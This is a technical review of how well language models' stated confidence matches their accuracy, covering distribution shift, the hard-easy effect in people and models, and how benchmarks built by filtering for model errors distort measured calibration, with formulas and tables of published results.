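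The score in this example is badly calibrated in both populations, so a stable relation between score and accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) has a simpler case, in which each score comes from only one input. The true probability is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but the model gives $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. At $x = 0.5$ the model's score is 92% and the true probability is 62%, whatever the mix. A company could correct such a score once and use the correction everywhere. The ECE of the uncorrected score would still depend on the mix, because the gap is zero at a score of 50% but 30 percentage points at 92%.

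Results on mathematics questions suggest that language models' confidence scores often lack this stability. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested recalibration, which uses graded examples to adjust confidence scores. Adjustments learned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but those learned on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. If the same raw score had corresponded to the same accuracy on both sets, an accurate adjustment would have worked in both directions.

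Testing calibration in each group separately gives some protection against a change in the mix. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns patients a 90% probability of illness, when 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If equal numbers of these patients come from each hospital, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. But a classifier that is calibrated in each hospital is calibrated for every mixture of the two, because the proportion of patients who are ill matches the predicted probability in both hospitals, and so also in any weighted average of them.

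The company could therefore test how-to questions and account questions separately. If the model is calibrated on both, it will stay calibrated when their proportions change, as long as the questions within each group stay similar. If customers' account questions are harder than those in the test, the test result may not hold for that group. Multicalibration, which adjusts scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once, reduces this risk only for the groups the company has chosen.

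### Causes, effects and the mix of patients

When medical researchers move a prediction model to a new hospital, they want to know whether it will stay calibrated and whether it will still separate patients with the disease from those without it. They call this separation "discrimination" and usually measure it by AUROC. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), the answer depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

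Prognosis usually predicts an effect. For example, a model may use age and diabetes to predict whether a patient will have a heart attack or similar event within ten years. A diabetes clinic has a different mix of patients from a family practice. But if the model includes the risk factors that matter, patients with the same age and diabetes status have the same risk in both places, so calibration survives. Discrimination changes because it depends on how much the patients' risks differ.

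Diagnosis usually works in the other direction, because a doctor infers a cause from its effects. A stroke changes a brain scan, and strokes are more common among patients at a specialist stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital. If strokes look the same on a scan in both places, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. But the same scan indicates a higher probability of stroke at the stroke centre, so a model calibrated in the ordinary hospital will give probabilities that are too low there.

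Van Amsterdam therefore defines a shift in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. He takes much of the theory from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which points out that many familiar machine-learning tasks infer causes from effects. When a person writes a 7, for example, the intention to write it causes the image, and the computer has to infer the intention from the image.

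Van Amsterdam illustrated the framework with a simulation of three settings: a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the prognostic version, each patient's measurement fully determined their risk, and only the distribution of risks differed between settings. In the diagnostic version, the measurement averaged 0 in people without the disease and 1 in people with it, and prevalence was 20%, 33% or 50%. For each version, he trained a model in each setting and tested it in all three. The prognostic models kept their calibration across settings but changed in discrimination, and the diagnostic models did the reverse.

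The diagnostic result is easy to check by hand. A measurement of 0.5 is equally likely with or without the disease, so it leaves the probability of disease at the prevalence, which is 20% in the screening programme and 50% in the hospital. The simulation illustrates the theory, but it can't show whether real models behave this way, because its generated data satisfy the theory's assumptions by design.

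For evidence from real models, he reanalysed data from a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. He kept the models with an AUROC from both the original study and at least one later validation, which left 1,170 validations of 342 models. Only 16 of these validations, covering 11 models, concerned diagnosis. For each validation he calculated the relative change in AUROC above the chance level of 0.5:

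$$\delta = \frac{(\text{AUROC}_{\text{later}} - 0.5) - (\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5)}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

The theory predicts that $\delta$ will vary more for prognostic models, and its variance was about 8.2 times as high for them (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This is weak support, since sixteen validations are few and many of the prognostic ones are not independent because they tested the same models. Sampling error also adds to the variance, so smaller prognostic studies could produce the same pattern. The review contained no quantitative data on calibration, so the reanalysis did not test the claim that matters most here.

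Van Amsterdam acknowledges that it may be too crude to treat all diagnostic models as predicting causes from effects, since many also use causes of the disease, such as age. He also mentions the spectrum effect, which the framework does not predict. In the coronavirus antibody study, for example, infection caused the antibodies, but infected people produced different amounts, so infection was not a uniform cause.

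Van Amsterdam also argues that if both calibration and discrimination stay the same in a new setting, the two settings were probably too similar to reveal much about robustness. A company that gets the same ECE and AUROC on a second benchmark may have chosen one similar to the first.

### The kind of calibration that the theorem requires

Confidence scores seem to resemble prognosis, because a question comes before its answer and its difficulty helps determine whether the answer is correct. Their calibration should therefore survive a change in the mix of questions if it is the kind van Amsterdam's theorem requires, which is stronger than the kind benchmarks measure.

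Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of the event. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions not be too extreme or too moderate overall. Moderate calibration means that the event happens to 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, and so on for every other risk. Strong calibration, which they call a "utopic goal", requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. Calibration of language models usually means the moderate level.

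Van Amsterdam's formal definition of calibration is also the moderate one. However, his theorem measures the error separately for every input $x$,

$$\xi(x) = |f(x) - P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $Y = 1$ means that the event happens. It assumes that this error is zero for every input that occurs in the original population. That is strong calibration. The proof is then short, because an error that is zero for every input has an average of zero under any mix. The theorem also assumes that the new population contains no kinds of input that were absent from the original one.

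The easy and hard questions satisfy the definition but not the theorem's assumption. Their errors $\xi$ are 0.05 and 0.15, so the average error on the benchmark is 0.075 even though the ECE is zero. With 25% easy questions, the average rises to 0.125. Van Amsterdam notes that average calibration will generally change if the error depends on the input.

The assumption holds only if a confidence score equals the expected accuracy $\mu(x)$ on every question. Real scores can be far from it, as Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on hard factual questions showed. The main problem is that questions with very different chances of a correct answer can receive the same score. Rounding to multiples of five is a small part of the problem, since it moves a score by at most 2.5 percentage points.

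A company that sees only the score is also in a different causal situation, which Van Amsterdam calls a fork. The question and the model together determine both the score and whether the answer is correct, but the score does not make the answer correct. In Van Amsterdam's example, a doctor predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers, which are a sign of smoking and not a cause of cancer. If the common cause becomes more or less frequent, neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to stay the same, so the company can't rely on the benchmark's AUROC either.

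### Three kinds of shift

Researchers distinguish kinds of change by what stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) gives standard definitions of covariate shift and label shift, and Schölkopf and colleagues add concept drift, a change in the relation between input and outcome. Applied to a language model's answers, they look like this:

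| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of questions | The chance of a correct answer to each question |
| Label shift | The share of right answers | The distribution of confidence among right answers, and among wrong answers |
| Change in the relation | The chance of a correct answer to the same question | Possibly the mix of questions |

The example with easy and hard questions is a covariate shift, because only the proportions changed and no question became harder. But to someone who sees only the confidence scores, it looks like the relation between confidence and accuracy has changed, because accuracy at 90% confidence has fallen from 90% to 80%. So a confidence score can lose its calibration even though questions come before answers.

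Label shift breaks calibration even for a score that makes the best possible use of the input, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates. It is also easy to correct. If overall accuracy changes from $a$ to $a'$, Bayes' rule gives the corrected confidence:

$$c' = \frac{c\,\dfrac{a'}{a}}{c\,\dfrac{a'}{a} + (1-c)\,\dfrac{1-a'}{1-a}}$$

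For example, if overall accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, a calibrated score of 90% should be corrected to about 69%. This assumes that the distribution of confidence scores stays the same among right answers and among wrong answers, which is equivalent to assuming fixed sensitivity and specificity at every confidence threshold. AUROC then stays the same too. The assumption fails if harder questions lead to errors with higher or lower confidence than before.

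Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested how much such a correction achieves. He studied a separate program that reads the early steps of a coding agent's work and predicts whether the agent will succeed, so that developers can stop the run early. The predictor was trained on other agents, and all ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Cao corrected its scores using each new agent's true success rate, which a developer would not normally know in advance.

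Even after this correction, the predictor was overconfident by about 0.14 when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and by about 0.11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Label shift alone can't explain these errors. But differences between agents were mostly small, and the two large errors did not appear on a second benchmark, so they may be specific to these agents on these tasks.

A change in the relation is different because the model no longer has the same chance of answering an old question correctly. The company might move a setting to another menu, making last week's right answer wrong today, or the vendor might update the model. Reweighting old benchmark results can't correct for either event, because the results are out of date.

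Any of these shifts could lower accuracy at 90% confidence from 90% to 80%. Hard questions could have risen from 25% to 75% of the answers at that confidence. Under label shift, overall accuracy could have fallen from 80% to 64%. Or the questions could be the same, but some of the model's answers could now be out of date. The company could ask the model the old questions again and grade the answers against current facts. If accuracy on them has fallen by more than chance would explain, the relation has changed. If it has not, the company can compare the model's confidence in its right answers on the benchmark with its confidence in its right answers to customers, and do the same for wrong answers. Label shift is plausible only if the distributions are similar in both comparisons.

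## Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

When questions get harder, people become less accurate and less confident, but their confidence usually falls by less than their accuracy. They end up overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and many language models show it too. If the software company's customers ask questions that are harder for the model than the benchmark's, the model will probably be more overconfident with customers than it was in the test.

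A simple formula describes the effect. Let $a$ be the accuracy on a set of questions, and suppose that mean confidence changes by $s$ points for every point that accuracy changes. If confidence and accuracy are equal at an accuracy of $a^*$, overconfidence is

$$O = (1-s)(a^* - a).$$

If $s = 1$, confidence changes as much as accuracy does, and overconfidence is zero at every level of difficulty. If $s = 0$, confidence never changes, and every point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence.

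### The effect in people

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published the classic description of this effect in 1977. In their experiments, volunteers chose between two answers to a question and estimated the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, had already summarised this work. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so the volunteers adjusted their confidence for difficulty, but not enough. When the researchers gave a hard test and an easy test to separate groups, they got essentially the same calibration curves as when hard and easy questions were mixed in one test.

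In much of this work, a question counted as hard if many volunteers had answered it wrongly. That exaggerates the effect, because some questions look hard only because the volunteers were unlucky. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, therefore fixed the difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and they classed a question as hard if the numbers were close. Participants answered 81% of the easy half correctly and 58% of the hard half. Some participants had no training, some had practised with feedback on their calibration, and eight were experts on the subject, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

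| | Change in confidence per point of accuracy ($s$) | Accuracy at which confidence would match ($a^*$) | Accuracy on this test | Overconfidence on this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.37 | 78% | 68% | 0.057 |
| Trained | 0.30 | 63% | 67% | −0.029 |
| Experts | 0.60 | 58% | 75% | −0.068 |

The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and apparently overcorrected. They adjusted their confidence for difficulty more than the others did, but still much too little.

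The trained group had the best calibration on this test, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that it may just have been lucky to get a test of the right difficulty. According to the formula, if every group got 75% right, the untrained group would have the smallest error, about 0.02, compared with −0.08 for the trained group and −0.07 for the experts. If every group got 60% right, the untrained group would have the largest error, 0.11, and the experts would have almost no error. A model can therefore look well calibrated on a benchmark simply because its accuracy there is close to its own $a^*$.

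### Noise, luck and the ends of the scale

Random noise in reported confidence can produce this effect without any psychological bias. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) proposed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that people may have perfectly calibrated judgements but add random noise when they report them. Suppose a woman always judges her chances correctly, but the number she writes down is ten points too high or ten points too low, with equal probability. When she is guessing between two answers, her true chance is 50%. She writes 60% half the time and 50% the other half, because the scale doesn't go down to 40%. Her mean confidence is therefore 55%, which is five points too high. When she is certain and always right, she writes 90% or 100%, so her mean confidence is five points too low. When her true chance is 75%, she writes 65% or 85%, and the errors cancel on average.

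Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose her true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% on every test, but she happens to get 80% right on one test and 70% on another. She will look underconfident by five points on the first and overconfident by five on the second. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated how much of the human effect comes from luck and the ends of the scale. In 17 of their own data sets, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every point that accuracy rose. After they corrected for both problems, the drop shrank to 0.20 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. They also argue that experimenters' choice of questions contributes to overconfidence, which is a separate dispute.

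Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that the effect appears across a series of tests exactly when

$$\text{sd}(\text{confidence}) \times \text{corr}(\text{confidence}, \text{accuracy}) < \text{sd}(\text{accuracy}),$$

where sd is the standard deviation across tests and corr is the correlation. This is the same as saying that $s$, estimated by regressing mean confidence on accuracy, is below 1. A bored student who picks confidence numbers at random meets the condition. But so does a judge with perfect calibration on every question, because luck makes accuracy vary between short tests. Merkle concludes that the mere presence of the effect cannot show what causes it.

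The company still needs to distinguish noise from luck on a small benchmark, because only the effect of noise will recur with customers. A noisy score near the bottom of the scale is too high on average, wherever it is measured. Luck can't explain much of the 1980 result, since each half of the test had 250 questions and the researchers had fixed the questions' difficulty in advance. Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of the noise account use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. That objection matters for theories of the mind, but a wrong answer given with 90% confidence misleads a customer whatever the cause.

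### Eleven models on six question sets

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for the effect. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they carried it out. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The researchers classed the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model gave its confidence as a number.

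Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Weighting the paper's detailed results by the number of questions gives lower figures, 81% and 72%, but the same gap of nine points. The gap varied greatly between question sets. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
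| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | 17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, but overconfidence did not rise steadily with difficulty. The sets also differ in subject and format. In HaluEval, for example, the models only rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were deliberately false.

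The logic puzzles show the effect more clearly because every model answered the same questions. GPT-4o solved 36% of them with a mean confidence of 86%, while o3 solved 97% with a mean confidence of 82%. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points, and o3 was underconfident by 15. Anyone who saw only the confidence scores would have preferred GPT-4o. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers kept only the 86 puzzles, out of 230, that all 11 models had answered in a usable form.

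### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set of questions about how long people live, to vary difficulty without changing the subject. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. It might answer 78, with 35% confidence. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age or the permitted error, called the radius, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

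The researchers did not need to wait for anyone to die, because US government life tables give the probability $q_i$ that a person of a given sex who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. For a person who has reached age $m$, the probability that a guess $g$ is within $r$ years of the truth is

$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} q_i \prod_{j=m}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $m$ to age $i$, and multiplying it by $q_i$ gives the chance of dying at age $i$. For a guess of 78 with a radius of one year, the formula adds the chances of dying at 77, 78 and 79. The model is calibrated on this question if its stated confidence equals $p$.

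Difficulty is 1 minus the value of $p$ for the best possible guess. If even the best guess has only a 20% chance of being close enough, the difficulty is 0.8. This measure does not depend on which questions the models happened to get wrong. The researchers had planned to mark each guess as inside or outside the right range, but they used the exact probability instead, which removes the luck that complicates the human studies.

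At the hardest level, a radius of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. At the easiest level, 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy rose by 82, which makes $s$ about 0.56. The guesses were close to the best possible ones, which would have scored 56.8% on average. The reasoning models scored 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%. Nearly all of the difference in calibration between the two groups came from their confidence.

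### What a harder mix would do

Michael and colleagues also fitted a line to each model's overconfidence as a function of difficulty. Its slope is the increase in overconfidence as difficulty goes from 0 to 1. Since the guesses were nearly as good as possible, this slope is roughly $1 - s$.

If the mean difficulty of the questions rises by 0.2, so that the best possible accuracy falls from, say, 70% to 50%, overconfidence is expected to increase by 0.2 times the slope.

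| | Slope | Added overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, mean | 0.168 | 3 |
| Chat models, mean | 0.732 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (lowest) | 0.053 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (highest) | 0.996 | 20 |

This calculation illustrates the size of the effect within one task, but it is not a forecast for customer questions, whose difficulty no one can determine from a life table.

Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Small random errors around a good judgement would not produce a slope that high, so the kind of noise Erev and colleagues described is an unlikely explanation for this model, though it remains plausible for the reasoning models with low slopes.

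Some of the models may have learned the life tables in training. An automated check found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. When the researchers kept only answers with no such signs, the mean slopes stayed similar to before, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But that left at most 45 answers each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The Claude reasoning models are better evidence that low slopes don't require memorised tables. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 answers without signs of memorisation and a slope of 0.177.

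### From life tables to customers' questions

In LifeEval, the model is uncertain because no amount of knowledge would tell it when a particular man will die. The question also states the radius, so the model can tell how hard the question is. By contrast, when a customer asks the company's model where to find a setting, there is a definite answer that the model may not know, and the question may not reveal that the company moved the setting last week.

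The other question sets suggest that good results on LifeEval do not carry over to such cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a low slope on LifeEval, but its mean confidence on the logic puzzles was 81% and its accuracy was 42%. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence in the answers supplied by HaluEval was 96%, although only 52% of them were true. A low slope on LifeEval shows that a model can adjust its confidence when the difficulty is visible, but not that its confidence will fall when it lacks knowledge.

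The models in this study also date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do much better on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points, but that is an average over one set of pictures, and opposite errors on easy and hard portraits could have cancelled out. The same model was less well calibrated in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six laboratories on questions they had to research. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, a range in which the models were often right far less than 90% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence scores more widely. Of the 167 wrong answers from all the models, 120 had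 a confidence of about 80 or more.

On an unfamiliar task, a model's confidence can be almost constant. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is close to the case where $s = 0$. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident on average when they were wrong than when they were right.

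Contrary to the usual pattern, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of their question categories, including questions whose answers a model could hardly know. On those questions, high-performing models tended to give 25% confidence, the figure for a random guess, but were right more often. A model that recognises a whole type of question as unanswerable can therefore avoid the overconfidence that models usually show on hard questions.

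*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) reports good calibration over a wide range of difficulty. Godoy tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The highest-confidence answers were more than 90% accurate, accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose, and the models were less confident on questions they rated as harder. This is evidence that confidence can be useful on varied questions. But average accuracy fell from 86% on the national exam to 61% on the hardest engineering exam, and Godoy gives no calibration figures for each exam. The correlation with difficulty doesn't rule out overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, because the volunteers in the 1970s had a correlation of 0.91 and still showed both.

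Models may have information about difficulty that their confidence scores don't reflect. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 standard and hard tasks, then rate several aspects of their own performance from 1 to 10, including confidence and effort. Confidence was persistently too high, while the effort ratings gave less optimistic estimates of success. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, but confidence and self-rated ability predicted success better on tasks that depended on recalling facts, as many customers' questions do.

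## How choosing difficult questions distorts measured calibration

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and many benchmarks are hard on purpose. Benchmark developers often try candidate questions on existing models and keep only those a model gets wrong. This selection can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The software company would have the same problem if its engineers built a test set from customer questions that the model had already answered badly.

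### How questions get into a benchmark

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. "I don't know" did not count as wrong, so the rule favours questions that models guess at over questions they decline to answer.

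Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects, has a stricter rule. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested every submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only submissions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question with a free-text answer passed only if every model tested got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 passed.

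In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose questions that people find easy, but they also filtered them by model errors. They asked five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each candidate question four times, and kept only questions with at least one error among the 20 answers.

Some of these rules are much stricter than others. The table shows the share of questions that would pass each rule if every response had the same chance of being right, independently of the others.

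| Benchmark | Rule for keeping a question | Share kept if responses are right 50% of the time | Share kept if responses are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | At least one of 4 answers is wrong | 94% | 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (free-text answers, no image) | All 6 models are wrong | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| Humanity's First Exam | At least one of 20 answers is wrong | Almost 100% | 88% |

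Real models often fail on the same questions, so the true shares are different, but the order of strictness is clear.

Researchers also select whole benchmarks by difficulty. Wei and colleagues describe two older sets of factual questions as too easy for current models, and Phan and colleagues wrote their exam because models had passed 90% accuracy on MMLU. The new sets also become easier as models improve. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes a September 2026 update to a rolling version, in which the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

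Benchmark authors also remove ambiguous questions. SimpleQA's writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 groups of related questions because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers or similar defects. This makes grading fairer, but customers' questions don't go through this kind of check.

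### Selecting answers by whether they are right

The effect is easiest to calculate when the selection applies directly to the answers that the evaluator will score. Suppose the evaluator keeps each right answer with probability $s_1$ and each wrong one with probability $s_0$. Let $a$ be the accuracy at some confidence level before the selection and $a'$ the accuracy after it. Right answers then make up a share

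$$a' = \frac{s_1 a}{s_1 a + s_0 (1-a)}$$

of the answers that remain. Dividing this by the share of wrong answers gives a simpler formula for the odds of being right:

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{s_1}{s_0} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The selection multiplies the odds by the same factor, $s_1/s_0$, at every confidence level.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, so 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If an evaluator keeps all 200 wrong answers and half of the right ones, 400 of the remaining 600 are right, so accuracy is 67%. The model now looks overconfident by 13 points, although its answers and confidence scores haven't changed.

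The same factor has different effects at different confidence levels. In this table, the model is calibrated before selection, and the evaluator keeps every wrong answer.

| Confidence | Accuracy if half of the right answers remain | Accuracy if a tenth of the right answers remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% |

If no right answers remain, accuracy is zero at every level, and any confidence above zero looks excessive.

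The evaluator has discarded right answers without looking at their confidence, so this is a case of label shift. AUROC therefore stays the same, apart from sampling noise, as long as some right answers remain. The selection resembles recruiting fixed numbers of sick and healthy people for a medical study. A benchmark selected this way could give a correct AUROC and a badly misleading ECE for the same scores.

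Kelly and colleagues' human data show selection by outcome in the opposite direction, favoring questions people answered correctly. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them had solved. The people were right 80.3% of the time on all 315 questions and 90.8% of the time on the 136 in the final benchmark, with no new answers collected. The three-out-of-four rule explains the whole increase, since accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 questions that passed it. If these people had reported 80% confidence, which would have been correct for all 315 questions, they would look underconfident by about 11 points on the final benchmark. Kelly and colleagues sensibly used the human answers to all 315 questions to compare which categories people and models find hard.

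A company could make its model worse by trusting a benchmark whose questions were selected for errors. If its engineers lowered the model's 80% confidence scores to 67% to match the example above, the model would become underconfident with customers and send too many good replies to human agents for checking.

### When the filter uses other models or earlier answers

Benchmark authors don't usually score the answers they used to filter questions. They filter with one group of models and later test others, or ask the same models the questions again. The distortion is then usually smaller, and it can disappear.

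Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of a large set of questions and gets 80% of them right. Engineers ask each question once, discard the ones the model gets right, and ask the rest again. The model's accuracy on the second round depends on how its chance of answering correctly varies among the original questions.

| Chance of a right answer, among questions with 80% confidence | Accuracy on the second attempt |
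|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% |
| 95% on half of them, 65% on the other half | 69% |
| 100% on four fifths of them, 0% on one fifth | 0% |

In the top row, the model failed the remaining questions only by bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the second attempt. In the bottom row, the model fails the same questions every time, so asking again changes nothing. The middle row is a mixture, and questions with a 65% chance make up most of the failures, so they are overrepresented on the second attempt.

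The same reasoning works when a different model does the filtering. Let $\mu(x)$ be the tested model's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, as before, and let $\nu(x)$ be the filtering model's chance. The authors keep a question with probability $s_1$ if the filtering model gets it right and $s_0$ if it gets it wrong. Let $K$ be the share of questions at confidence $c$ that they keep. If the tested model was calibrated at $c$ before the filtering, its overconfidence there afterwards is

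$$O_c = \frac{(s_0 - s_1)\,\text{Cov}(\mu, \nu \mid c)}{K}.$$

This assumes that the tested model's confidence depends only on the question, and that the two models' responses are independent once the question is fixed. The covariance measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same questions among those with confidence $c$. If the model filters its own questions, as in the table, the covariance becomes the variance of $\mu$. In the middle row, this variance is 0.0225, and dividing it by the 20% of questions that remain gives 0.11, the drop in accuracy from 80% to 69%. For a panel of models, $\nu$ is the chance that the panel's answers would get the question rejected.

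The distortion is therefore large if the filter is strict, if few questions pass it, and if the tested model shares weaknesses with the filtering models that its confidence scores don't reflect. Filtering doesn't distort the calibration of a model whose confidence equals its expected accuracy on every question, because $\mu$ doesn't vary among questions with the same confidence. Its accuracy will be low on a hard benchmark, but so will its confidence. The distortion affects models for which $\mu$ varies widely among questions with the same confidence, the problem that grouping loss measures. Unlike in the pure case, AUROC can also change, because the filter changes which questions the model answers.

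Real models fall between the extremes in the table. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. Their strictest score requires a model to answer four related questions correctly four times each. On average, about half of the shortfall in this score came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

A filter based on older models' errors can have little effect on the measured calibration of a newer model that no longer makes them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the questions had been collected. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, even though every question had been answered incorrectly by at least one earlier model.

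SimpleQA's filter relied on OpenAI models, so Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models to see whether the questions were hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, but it declined to answer 35% of them. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The questions are evidently hard for both models, but the comparison can't show whether the filter lowered GPT-4o's scores more, because Claude answered selectively.

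Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested stated too much confidence. They also measured how often 100 answers to the same question agreed, and for o1-preview this agreement roughly matched accuracy. The filter did not make every kind of score look overconfident, which suggests that it was not the main reason stated confidence was too high. But the agreement scores might have looked underconfident on unfiltered questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

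### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They reported a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is at least as high as the ECE for the same bins.

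| Model | Used to filter the questions? | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80% |

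The four filtering models scored above zero partly because the researchers asked them the questions again, and a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Multiple-choice questions also allowed some correct guesses. But o1 failed 92% of the questions, so bad luck does not explain most of the failures. Grok 2 was not used in the filtering and did about as badly as GPT-4o, which suggests that the models shared many weaknesses.

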